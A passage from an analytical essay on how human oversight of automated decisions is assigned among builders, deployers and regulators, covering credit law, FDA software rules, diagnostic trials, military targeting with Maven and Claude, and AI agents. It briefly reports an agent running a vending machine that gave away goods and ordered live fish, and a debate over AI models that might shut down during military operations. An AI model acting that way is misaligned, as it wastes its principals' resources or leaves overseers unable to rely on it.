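The third condition explicitly rules out automation bias, and the first gives the reviewer something to check the output against. A loan officer who looked only at the score would meet neither. The fourth depends on the builder, which must tell deployers the system's known limitations and, where applicable, give them instructions for the review.

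The weak point is that a deployer must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a review costs 20 dollars in staff time and the lender expects to earn 15 dollars on a small loan, the lender could argue that no review is reasonable, even if being refused the loan matters a great deal to the applicant. The law might not help Uber's drivers, because it covers work only where there is or may be an employer-employee relationship, and it exempts some fraud prevention.

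Enforcement also looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Legislators provided $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of an additional full-time employee.

Colorado handles blame better. In discrimination cases, courts must divide fault between builder and deployer according to what each did wrong. A contract that makes one of them cover liability for the other's acts is generally void, so a powerful builder usually can't use its standard terms to make a small employer pay for discrimination caused by the builder's design. The builder isn't liable under these provisions if the employer used the system in a way the builder had not intended, advertised or agreed to.

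### Who holds the records

All of these laws depend on somebody being able to find out how the decision was made. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, its configuration, the thresholds, or the later processing that shaped the result. The supplier may also have updated the model since, so running the same application again can give a different answer.

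For a refused loan, the records might be spread out like this:

| What the applicant wants to know | Who probably has the record |
|---|---|
| Was the information about me correct? | The credit agency and the bank, each for its own data |
| Which factors lowered my score? | The credit agency |
| Which version of the model scored me? | The credit agency, or its own supplier |
| What score did I need? | The bank |
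| Did anyone read my application? | The bank, if it kept a log |

If the agency's software runs on another company's language model, the agency may not be able to answer the third question itself, much like the builders of hiring tools that Punzi and colleagues studied.

The SCHUFA judgment places the duty to explain on the company that has the records. Colorado leaves that duty with the deployer and requires the builder to give the deployer the information it needs. But the builder may withhold trade secrets if it tells the deployer that it is doing so, and the deployer has to pass on details such as data sources only to the extent that it received them. An applicant could therefore get a very incomplete answer even if both companies obey the law.

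Having all the records in one company doesn't guarantee an answer either. Uber had built the system and held the records, yet it refused the drivers' requests, citing trade secrets. The Court of Appeal rejected that defence for the three drivers. It ordered Uber to reveal the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, according to the drivers' union ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied for two drivers and imposed the €584,000 in penalties. The judge said Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information", according to Personnel Today.

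A court can only order a company to disclose records that exist. A bank that buys scores should therefore have a contract that requires the agency to store the model version and the main factors with every score for as long as an applicant can challenge the refusal. The bank's own reviewers should note what evidence they looked at and whether it changed the result. Both records take little effort to make on the day of the decision, but neither company may be able to reconstruct them a year later.

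## Diagnostic software in hospitals: a regulator that knows the field

In medicine, a regulator can often set conditions on diagnostic software before anyone uses it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that advises doctors. Its involvement depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's advice.

### Software that a clinician can check

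In 2016 Congress decided that some of this software is not a device, which puts it outside the FDA's control. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that replaced a 2022 version in January, explains where the agency draws the line. To escape regulation, software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
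- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one. (Software that advises patients directly remains a device.)
- The builder intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

Under the condition on independent review, the clinician does part of the regulator's work. If a doctor can see why the software recommends a drug, and can disagree, the FDA has less reason to examine the software before doctors use it.

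The FDA would regulate the software that checks head scans for bleeding even if radiologists understood every flag, because the software analyses images. A clinician's ability to check the output can affect whether the FDA regulates software that works from records, written reports and guidelines.

The FDA's paired examples show that a small change in software can determine whether the agency intends to enforce its device rules. It does not intend to enforce them against the software in the middle column, provided that software meets the other conditions.

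| Task | Device rules not enforced | Device rules enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting heart trouble | Estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events | Estimates the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic pain | Does so for acute pain after an injury |
| Radiology reports | Drafts a summary from the radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
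| Lung transplants | Estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year, for planning | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

The radiology software becomes a regulated medical device when it starts to read images. In the other rows, the clinician has less time to think. The FDA reasons that urgency increases automation bias because the user cannot adequately consider other information. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the condition on independent review, however well the builder explains it. A Tesla driver who relied on an alert 1.65 seconds before impact also had too little time, but here the regulator considers that problem before the product goes on sale.

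The boundary is still vague. National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could describe many health care settings, so a builder may struggle to predict how the FDA will classify its product.

### What the FDA asks of the builder

In its guidance, the FDA recommends that a builder seeking the exemption state the software's purpose, the intended users and patients, and the information the software needs. The builder should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether the patients studied resemble their own. For each patient, the software should show relevant unknowns, such as a missing test result. The FDA warns against information overload and says some builders may need to test whether clinicians can use the information they receive.

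One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its builder trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and doctors have enough time to consider its advice. The FDA still counts it as a device, because the builder has not adequately disclosed which information the program uses, how the cases were distributed across sites and kinds of patient, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. If the builder disclosed all this, the program might no longer need the FDA's permission. The rule rewards builders for giving overseers better information, which has been hard to achieve under the law on credit scores.

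The guidance gives hospitals no duties. In its examples of exempt software, the clinician is "expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the sources. In a clinic that books a patient every ten minutes, the clinician could lack that time, but the software would remain exempt because the exemption depends on what the builder intended and disclosed. The guidance leaves it to the hospital to choose, train and empower the overseer and to run the reviews.

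An explanation also does not guarantee that anyone will use it to catch a mistake, as the experiments in Green's review show. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which 572 clinicians saw nine patient cases. Systematically biased AI made their diagnoses less accurate. The researchers noted a lack of data on whether explanations, which recent regulatory guidance had called for, reduce such errors.

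### Knee scans: a warning that did not work

The knee MRI experiment that Bauer cites shows how this can happen even when the clinician has the evidence on the screen. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked the same 200 scans for a torn ligament twice, at least 14 days apart. They saw the software's diagnosis in only one round, and the researchers randomised which round came first.

The software helped a great deal. The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without it to 96.4 percent with it. They still made 290 mistakes in the 8,000 readings with AI. In 132 of these, the software was wrong and the clinician had given the right answer without it. The researchers attributed those mistakes to automation bias, which gives the share that Bauer quotes:

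132 ÷ 290 ≈ 45.5 percent.

The software also corrected 833 mistakes, about six for every one it caused, so a hospital that removed it to avoid automation bias would end up with more mistakes. The 45.5 percent may be somewhat too high. In about 60 other readings, clinicians who had been wrong on their own gave the right answer even though the software was wrong. People evidently sometimes judge the same scan differently on another day, so the software may not have caused all of the 132 mistakes.

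The researchers had already tried the obvious remedies. They showed how confident the software was, added a colour to signal low confidence, gave examples of its mistakes and told the clinicians not to rely on it completely. The software still misled them most in a range where the screen showed only 25 percent confidence. In interviews with 20 of the clinicians afterwards, none accepted that the software had misled them. These results cast doubt on an uncertainty display like the one in the invented hospital, which would need testing before anyone assumed it would prevent 40 percent of the harm.

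These results mainly concern how the controls are built, and therefore the builder's role. The researchers proposed that the software should withhold its diagnosis when it is more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They simulated this by replacing the clinicians' assisted answers on 16 of the 200 scans with their unassisted ones. Cases in which the software misled clinicians fell from 132 to 77, while cases in which it corrected them fell only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes fell by 8.6 percent, from 290 to 265.

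*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores the same technique as a way to protect groups of patients for whom a system's predictions are less accurate.

The hospital would have to help, because the best range of outputs for the software to withhold its answers depended on who was reading the scans. Both ends of that range were lower for specialists than for clinicians without training in sports medicine. A builder can make the range adjustable, but only the hospital knows who will read scans on a given shift. It could find the right setting by having its staff read some old scans with and without the software.

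The laboratory differed from a ward in ways that could change the figures. The clinicians answered one question about each scan and had no patient in front of them. They averaged about nine seconds per scan with the software and 14 without it. A hospital decides whether to use the time saved for harder cases or for more cases.

### Colonoscopy: do doctors lose the skill to check?

A clinician who relies on software for long enough might become worse at the task it is meant to help with, and therefore worse at overseeing the software. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A standard measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

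*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. After that, whether an examination used the software depended on its date. The study compares unassisted examinations from about three months before and after the change. The 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

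The software may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients off their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed between the periods and that the study lacks data on how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel.

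With the software on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the earlier 28.4 percent, though that difference could be chance. If they had lost only the ability to work alone, the assisted rate should not have fallen, but busier clinics or different patients could have lowered both rates.

A later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

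| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among inexperienced endoscopists while they had the software was statistically significant. The experienced group is more like the Polish one, and its results make a fall as large as Poland's unlikely. But the two studies used different software and different measures, and some of the inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, identified direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The danger is plausible enough for hospitals to watch for, but it is not a reason to keep the software out.

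Checking whether the reviews catch errors includes watching for a decline in doctors' unassisted skill. This falls to the hospital, since the builder's software is switched off during unassisted examinations. Doctors need that skill most when the software fails. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried a detection tool for three months, found adenomas in 40.1 percent of examinations with it and 41.8 percent without, and did not keep it. The unit also tracks each endoscopist's detection rate and helps those with low rates improve.

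A small hospital would find this hard to do alone. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820

unassisted examinations before the software arrived and another 820 afterwards. One endoscopist might take years to do that many, so somebody has to combine the results of several hospitals.

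### Mammograms: one reader or two

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a rule for deciding how much human review each case needs. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

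In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of the two methods. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are missed at one screening and diagnosed before the next is due.

| Outcome | AI and one or two readers | Two readers, no AI |
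|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that the new method led to at most 20 percent more interval cancers than the old one. The confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so it met that limit, but the trial did not prove that the method reduces interval cancers.

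It also saved a lot of work. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the trial's earlier results: radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. If each mammogram would otherwise have had two readings, that leaves an average of

2 × (1 − 0.44) = 1.12 readings,

which implies that about 12 percent of mammograms got a second reader.

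The reviewer in the invented hospital looked at every case, but MASAI suggests that a hospital can get most of the benefit of a second reader by using one only for the riskiest cases, provided the software's risk score identifies them well. The trial does not show that one radiologist would be enough without the software. It also can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers changed the number of readers and added detection support at the same time.

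A screening programme can adopt such a rule, but it needs the builder to supply the score and keep its meaning stable. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one, on Norwegian mammograms. Of the cancers that screening had found, 87.1 percent scored 10 with the older version and 93.5 percent with the newer one. Under MASAI's rule, the update would cut the share of those cancers that only one radiologist reads from 12.9 to 6.5 percent. A different update could raise that share, even if the hospital kept the same rule. The builder should have to report such changes to its customers, and the programme should recheck its threshold before it installs an update.

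### California puts the duty on the insurer

After a doctor chooses a scan or treatment, the patient's insurer may still have to agree that it is medically necessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, must make that decision.

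The duty falls on the health plan or insurer, even when a contractor runs the software. The insurer must also make sure the tool considers each patient's medical history and circumstances and does not rely solely on group data, and it must periodically review the tool's performance. State regulators can inspect the tool.

The insurer is the right choice to run oversight because it hires the reviewers, sets their workload and saves money when they refuse care. A software builder controls none of this. An FDA-style review of the product would also miss the main danger, which is that a qualified doctor signs a list of refusals without opening the files.

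The law could still allow that to happen. It specifies who must decide but sets no minimum time for a decision, so an insurer could end up like Uber's team in Krakow, with reviewers whose influence it can't demonstrate. The state could ask each insurer how often its doctors approve care that the software marked for refusal. It could also have independent doctors re-examine a sample of the refusals.

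### What the FDA knows and what it cannot see

The FDA's guidance draws distinctions that a general regulator probably wouldn't. It treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, which makes software that analyses them a device. The FDA can also say in advance that a stroke alarm leaves too little time for independent review and that a list of arthritis treatments leaves enough, whereas the European draft standard leaves the builder to estimate reaction times.

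Medicine also has established ways to tell whether a reviewer was right. A biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer, while an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Zhou cites an American target of 35 percent for adenoma detection, so the profession already has a standard for acceptable performance on at least this task. A regulator with expertise in the field knows which of these measures to request and which predict harm to patients.

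But the FDA can know medicine well without knowing how a particular ward uses diagnostic software. It may never see exempt software, because a builder that believes its product meets the conditions for exemption can sell it without asking. For software regulated as a device, the agency can examine the product and the supporting evidence before the sale. It does not see a hospital assign the software to less experienced staff a year later, or cut the time for each scan.

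Reports of harm won't fill the gap. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but nobody files a report about a polyp that neither the doctor nor the software noticed. The patient may develop cancer years later, with no sign that the software played any part.

Routine performance data would reveal more. The Norwegian trial drew its data from Gastronet, a national registry that already records polyp detection, bowel cleansing and other quality measures. If hospitals also recorded whether the software was on, and which version, data from such a registry could be used to compare assisted and unassisted examinations across the country, and would cover 820 examinations far sooner than data from one clinic. A hospital would still have to deal with a falling detection rate on its own ward, but the builder and the regulator would have to deal with a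 fall at every hospital that had installed the same update.

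## Military targeting: the deployer also writes the rules

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, uses AI to help choose targets and also writes the rules on how people must control its weapons. It should know its field at least as well as the FDA knows medicine, and it can see how its own staff use the software. But it judges its own conduct, while the FDA regulates software used by hospitals it does not run.

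### Directive 3000.09

The main rule is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The design of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A trained operator must be able to understand the screen, see the system's status and know how to turn its functions on and off. The directive allows three kinds of weapon, which differ in what the human does:

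- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, so the operator is a gate.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but the operator can step in and stop it, as a switch.
- Other autonomous weapons need no further human action once somebody has activated them.

Several officials share the work of approving and testing these weapons.

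| Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Approval before use in the field | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Testing | The armed services run the tests; the research under secretary and the director of operational testing oversee them |
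| Training | The armed services certify that operators can exercise appropriate judgment |
| Urgent military need | The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals |

The senior approvals do not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised systems that fire at equipment, not people, to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack.

This division of roles is better than Uber's arrangement, where the head of operations was also the safety manager. But everyone in the table works for the department. The directive also doesn't bind other agencies. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

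The directive never defines "appropriate". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the wording had not changed since the 2012 version, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clarify it. Some vagueness is reasonable, because a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond and the planners of an air strike may have days. But somebody has to decide what is appropriate in each case, and the directive sets neither a minimum time for a review nor a limit on one person's workload.

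The 2023 text still appears to be in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still calling in July for the definitions to be updated.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also suggested which unit should strike a target and with which munitions.

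Directive 3000.09 may not have covered Maven, because it applies only to weapon systems, and Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them. Even if Maven counted as part of a weapon, that weapon would probably be semi-autonomous, a category that expressly includes weapons that identify and prioritise possible targets, as long as an operator makes the selection. Software that recommends a thousand targets to people who have little time to disagree is therefore exempt from the department's most demanding checks, which apply to a weapon that selects even one target by itself.

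The military told reporters that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News. How much that means depends partly on how long they had. Assume, purely for illustration, that ten people were reviewing targets at every moment of the first 24 hours. They would have had

10 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes per target.

| Reviewers on duty at all times (assumed) | One reviewer per target | Two separate reviewers per target |
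|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 10 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |

The real review times could have been longer, since planners may have checked many of the first day's targets before the war began, or shorter, because reviewers take breaks and have other duties. The pace also slowed after the first day. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, gives a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which works out to about 324 a day after the first. At that rate, the same ten people would have had 44 minutes for each target.

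If a proper check takes two hours, checking 1,000 targets in a day takes 2,000 hours of work, or about 84 people on duty around the clock. The US military could probably find 84 analysts, or it could strike fewer targets on the first day, so the deployer chose how much time each review got. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

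### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the places hit on the first day. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other reports differ slightly.

The building had once belonged to the military base next to it. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, which ran the war.

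Press reports differ on why nobody corrected this:

- An analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected. The Decoder attributes this account to the Los Angeles Times.
- The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and senior officers ignored them for "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
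- Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review blamed old intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, takes this from a Bloomberg investigation.
- People were at fault and not AI, according to the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

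Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

The wrong label came from an older military record, and Maven did not generate the target in any of these accounts. Palantir could therefore be right that its software worked as intended, and the officials could also be right that the military relied on it too much. Similarly, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 counted as working correctly under its certification rules.

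More review time might not have saved the school. A radiologist can check the software's flag against the scan, but a targeting officer who checks a recommendation against the outdated record it was based on will find that they match. Semafor notes that, without comparing current satellite photos to older ones, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military. A second reviewer with the same file would probably have reached the same conclusion.

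A better control would require new evidence. For example, the platform could block any fixed target from being passed on until somebody had examined an image less than 90 days old. The builder would have to program that block, but only the military could supply the images and decide who may bypass it. If CNN's sources are right, the platform already had warnings, but officers could proceed despite them.

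Palantir has little reason to add such a block if its customer doesn't want one. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent it, "so they don't get them". Lewis also thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

The Pentagon had still not published its investigation's findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, according to O'Connor. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, though an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

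The Pentagon chose the targets, is investigating the strike and decides what the public learns about it. Uber, by contrast, had no power to keep the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash secret. A nine-month wait is not unusual in itself, since the NTSB did not publish its full report until the year after the crash.

### What Anthropic could see

Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Washington Institute describes Claude as an "additional reasoning layer" within Maven. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The number of targets struck was similar, but this doesn't show that they were the ones Claude suggested, or that Claude had anything to do with the school.

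Asked about the strike in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

Amodei could describe how the military was supposed to use Claude, but if he didn't know whether it had helped to select the school, he couldn't know whether anyone had properly examined any recommendation it made. Tesla could count George McGee's 23 strikeouts because his car recorded them. Anthropic's model, by contrast, ran inside another company's platform, which a third organisation used in a war. A builder in that position can't run the reviews or check whether they catch errors.

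Before delivery, the builder can still test how often the model accepts an outdated record, tell the customer the results and train the model to state the age of its evidence. It could also ask for a contract that requires the customer to report serious errors, though a military customer may refuse. And it can prohibit some uses, as Anthropic tried to do.

### The dispute over contract terms

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a court's account, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and it refused the day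 before the deadline.

The government did far more than cancel a contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military.

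The ban on lethal autonomous warfare is a rule about which outputs need a human. Setting such rules is the first of the six jobs, so the two sides were arguing over who does that job. Their rules differ most on fully autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 allows with senior approval. Neither rule would clearly have prevented the strike on Minab, because the military's account implies that a person approved the target. If so, the strike was not autonomous, no matter how poor the review was.

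The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The appeals court in Washington accepted a similar concern, that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

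Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also argues that the government punished it for its views. In its latest petition, it warns that the appeals court's reasoning gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

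The Pentagon has the better argument about who should run oversight during a war. It has the intelligence, the staff and the authority to stop a strike, while Anthropic could not see what its model was doing, and voters did not choose Anthropic to set military policy. Anthropic is more persuasive on reliability, because it has tested the model and knows more about how it fails. A builder should be free to refuse to sell its product for a task it considers the product unfit for, and the customer can then buy elsewhere. The Pentagon's fear of a sudden shutdown justifies choosing another supplier, but it is a poor reason to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

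"Any lawful use" is also less reassuring because much of the detail on human review is in Directive 3000.09 rather than in law. The department can rewrite that directive, and its own deputy secretary can waive the required senior approvals.

The courts have split so far. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and she struck down one of the two designations and the wider bans. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and it was still pending in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full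 court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings before.

The judges are deciding whether the government may exclude a supplier, so their ruling won't settle how much human judgment a strike requires. They have also shown little wish to supervise the military's use of AI. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it was reluctant to impose "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

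A victory for Anthropic would protect builders that refuse, but it wouldn't guarantee human oversight of any particular weapon, because the Pentagon has other suppliers. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, reports that the government said it had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company, for strikes on Iran while defending Musk's data centre in a lawsuit. Only a rule that covers every supplier would close that gap, and Congress is the obvious body to write it. Congress could leave staffing to commanders but require recent evidence for each fixed target, a record of who bypassed a warning, and published findings when a strike kills civilians.

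## AI agents: a builder that cannot know the use

Anthropic's chief executive did not know what Claude had done for one military customer. A company that sells an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, may have thousands of customers. One might use it to book travel, another to change settings on a hospital's servers, and a third to order stock for a shop. The builder will never hear about most of these tasks.

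The builder's own tests are also a poor guide to how an agent will perform at a customer's site. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine in 2025. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to staff who asked for them. Months later, with newer models, improved oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, the system did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved a lot since then, but a builder still can't test its agent on every customer's staff.

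Agents also act faster than people can read. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* uses the example of an agent that answers mail for the head of a research group and handles dozens of items an hour. At 60 an hour, checking every item would take the head's whole day, at one minute each, and defeat the purpose of having the agent. Looking for patterns at the end of each week would take much less time, but it would be too late to recall a message that had revealed unpublished results. File deletions and bank transfers can be just as hard to undo.

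### Who controls what

Four parties usually share control of an agent. The model builder trains the language model. The product builder adds the tools, memory and interface that turn the model into an agent. The deployer gives the agent access to its own files and accounts, and the user, often one of the deployer's employees, gives it a task. One company can hold several of these roles. Wang (2026) notes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that Anthropic, a model builder, also hosts agents for its customers.

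A typical division looks like this, though products differ.

| Control | Model builder | Product builder | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Trains the model to refuse some actions | Decides which permissions a customer can grant separately | Grants access to files, accounts and money | May narrow the access for one task |
| Approval prompts | Trains the model to ask when it is unsure | Designs the prompt and makes the action wait | Decides which actions need approval, and from whom | Answers many of the prompts |
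| Logs | Records requests to the model | Records the agent's steps | Has outside records, such as bank statements | Sees the agent's summary |
| Shutdown | Can cut off access to the model | Can disable the product | Can cancel the agent's passwords and payment rights | Can press "stop" |

The deployer can choose only among the controls the product offers. If the product offers only full access to a mailbox, a company can't let the agent draft messages without also letting it send them. Logs are also scattered across companies, so reconstructing one bad action may require records from three of them.

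The deployer can shut the agent down most dependably, because it can cancel the agent's password without waiting for a supplier. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could do more damage than letting it finish, so the product builder has to design safe stopping points.

### Passing the duty on by contract

A model builder that can't see how customers use its model can still set conditions on that use. Anthropic and OpenAI publish usage policies, and Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was one such condition. A policy could also require a qualified person to review the model's output before it affects somebody's job, loan or medical treatment. The deployer would then have a contractual duty to run the review, even in a country with no law on the subject.

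The model builder cannot easily find out whether the customer complies. If its contracts and privacy law allow, it can search requests for signs of a restricted use, and a thousand CVs with an instruction to rank them would be easy to recognise. But any review by a recruiter happens after the ranking has left the model builder's servers, often in another company's software, so the model builder cannot tell whether anyone checked the ranking, or how carefully. If the customer runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the model builder sees neither the requests nor the rankings.

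When a model builder discovers a breach, it can warn the customer, suspend the service or sue. Suspension is quick and needs no court, but the customer also loses the model for harmless work, and the model builder loses revenue. A lawsuit is a poor remedy because the model builder has usually lost little. The rejected applicant has lost more but usually has no contract to sue on. If the model builder sells only to the product builder, it may have no contract with the deployer and has to rely on the product builder to pass the condition on.

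Such a condition would be easier to enforce if it required something that software can record. For example, the product could hold each decision until a named reviewer had opened the file and entered an answer. The product builder could then report how many decisions each customer made, how long reviewers took and how often they changed the result. Model builders could demand these figures in a few high-stakes fields without reading anyone's file. Without such evidence, the condition mainly helps the model builder blame its customer afterwards, much like the contract that required a small clinic to verify every result.

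### An agent that pays invoices

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that people do more of the oversight before the agent starts. The "principal", for whom the agent acts, writes down rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions (events that require the agent to hand over to a person). People still intervene while the agent is working, but mostly when one of these conditions is met. Afterwards, the principal checks the logs and revises the rules.

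The principal has to be more explicit than a manager is with an employee. If a supplier suddenly moved to a foreign bank, an experienced accounts clerk would phone to check without being told to. An agent may not, and the principal can't rely on a conversation to correct a misunderstanding.

In a business, the principal is usually the deployer. Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay 100 invoices every working day. Ninety are for less than 1,000 euros and average 300 euros, and the other ten are larger. The company has three controls.

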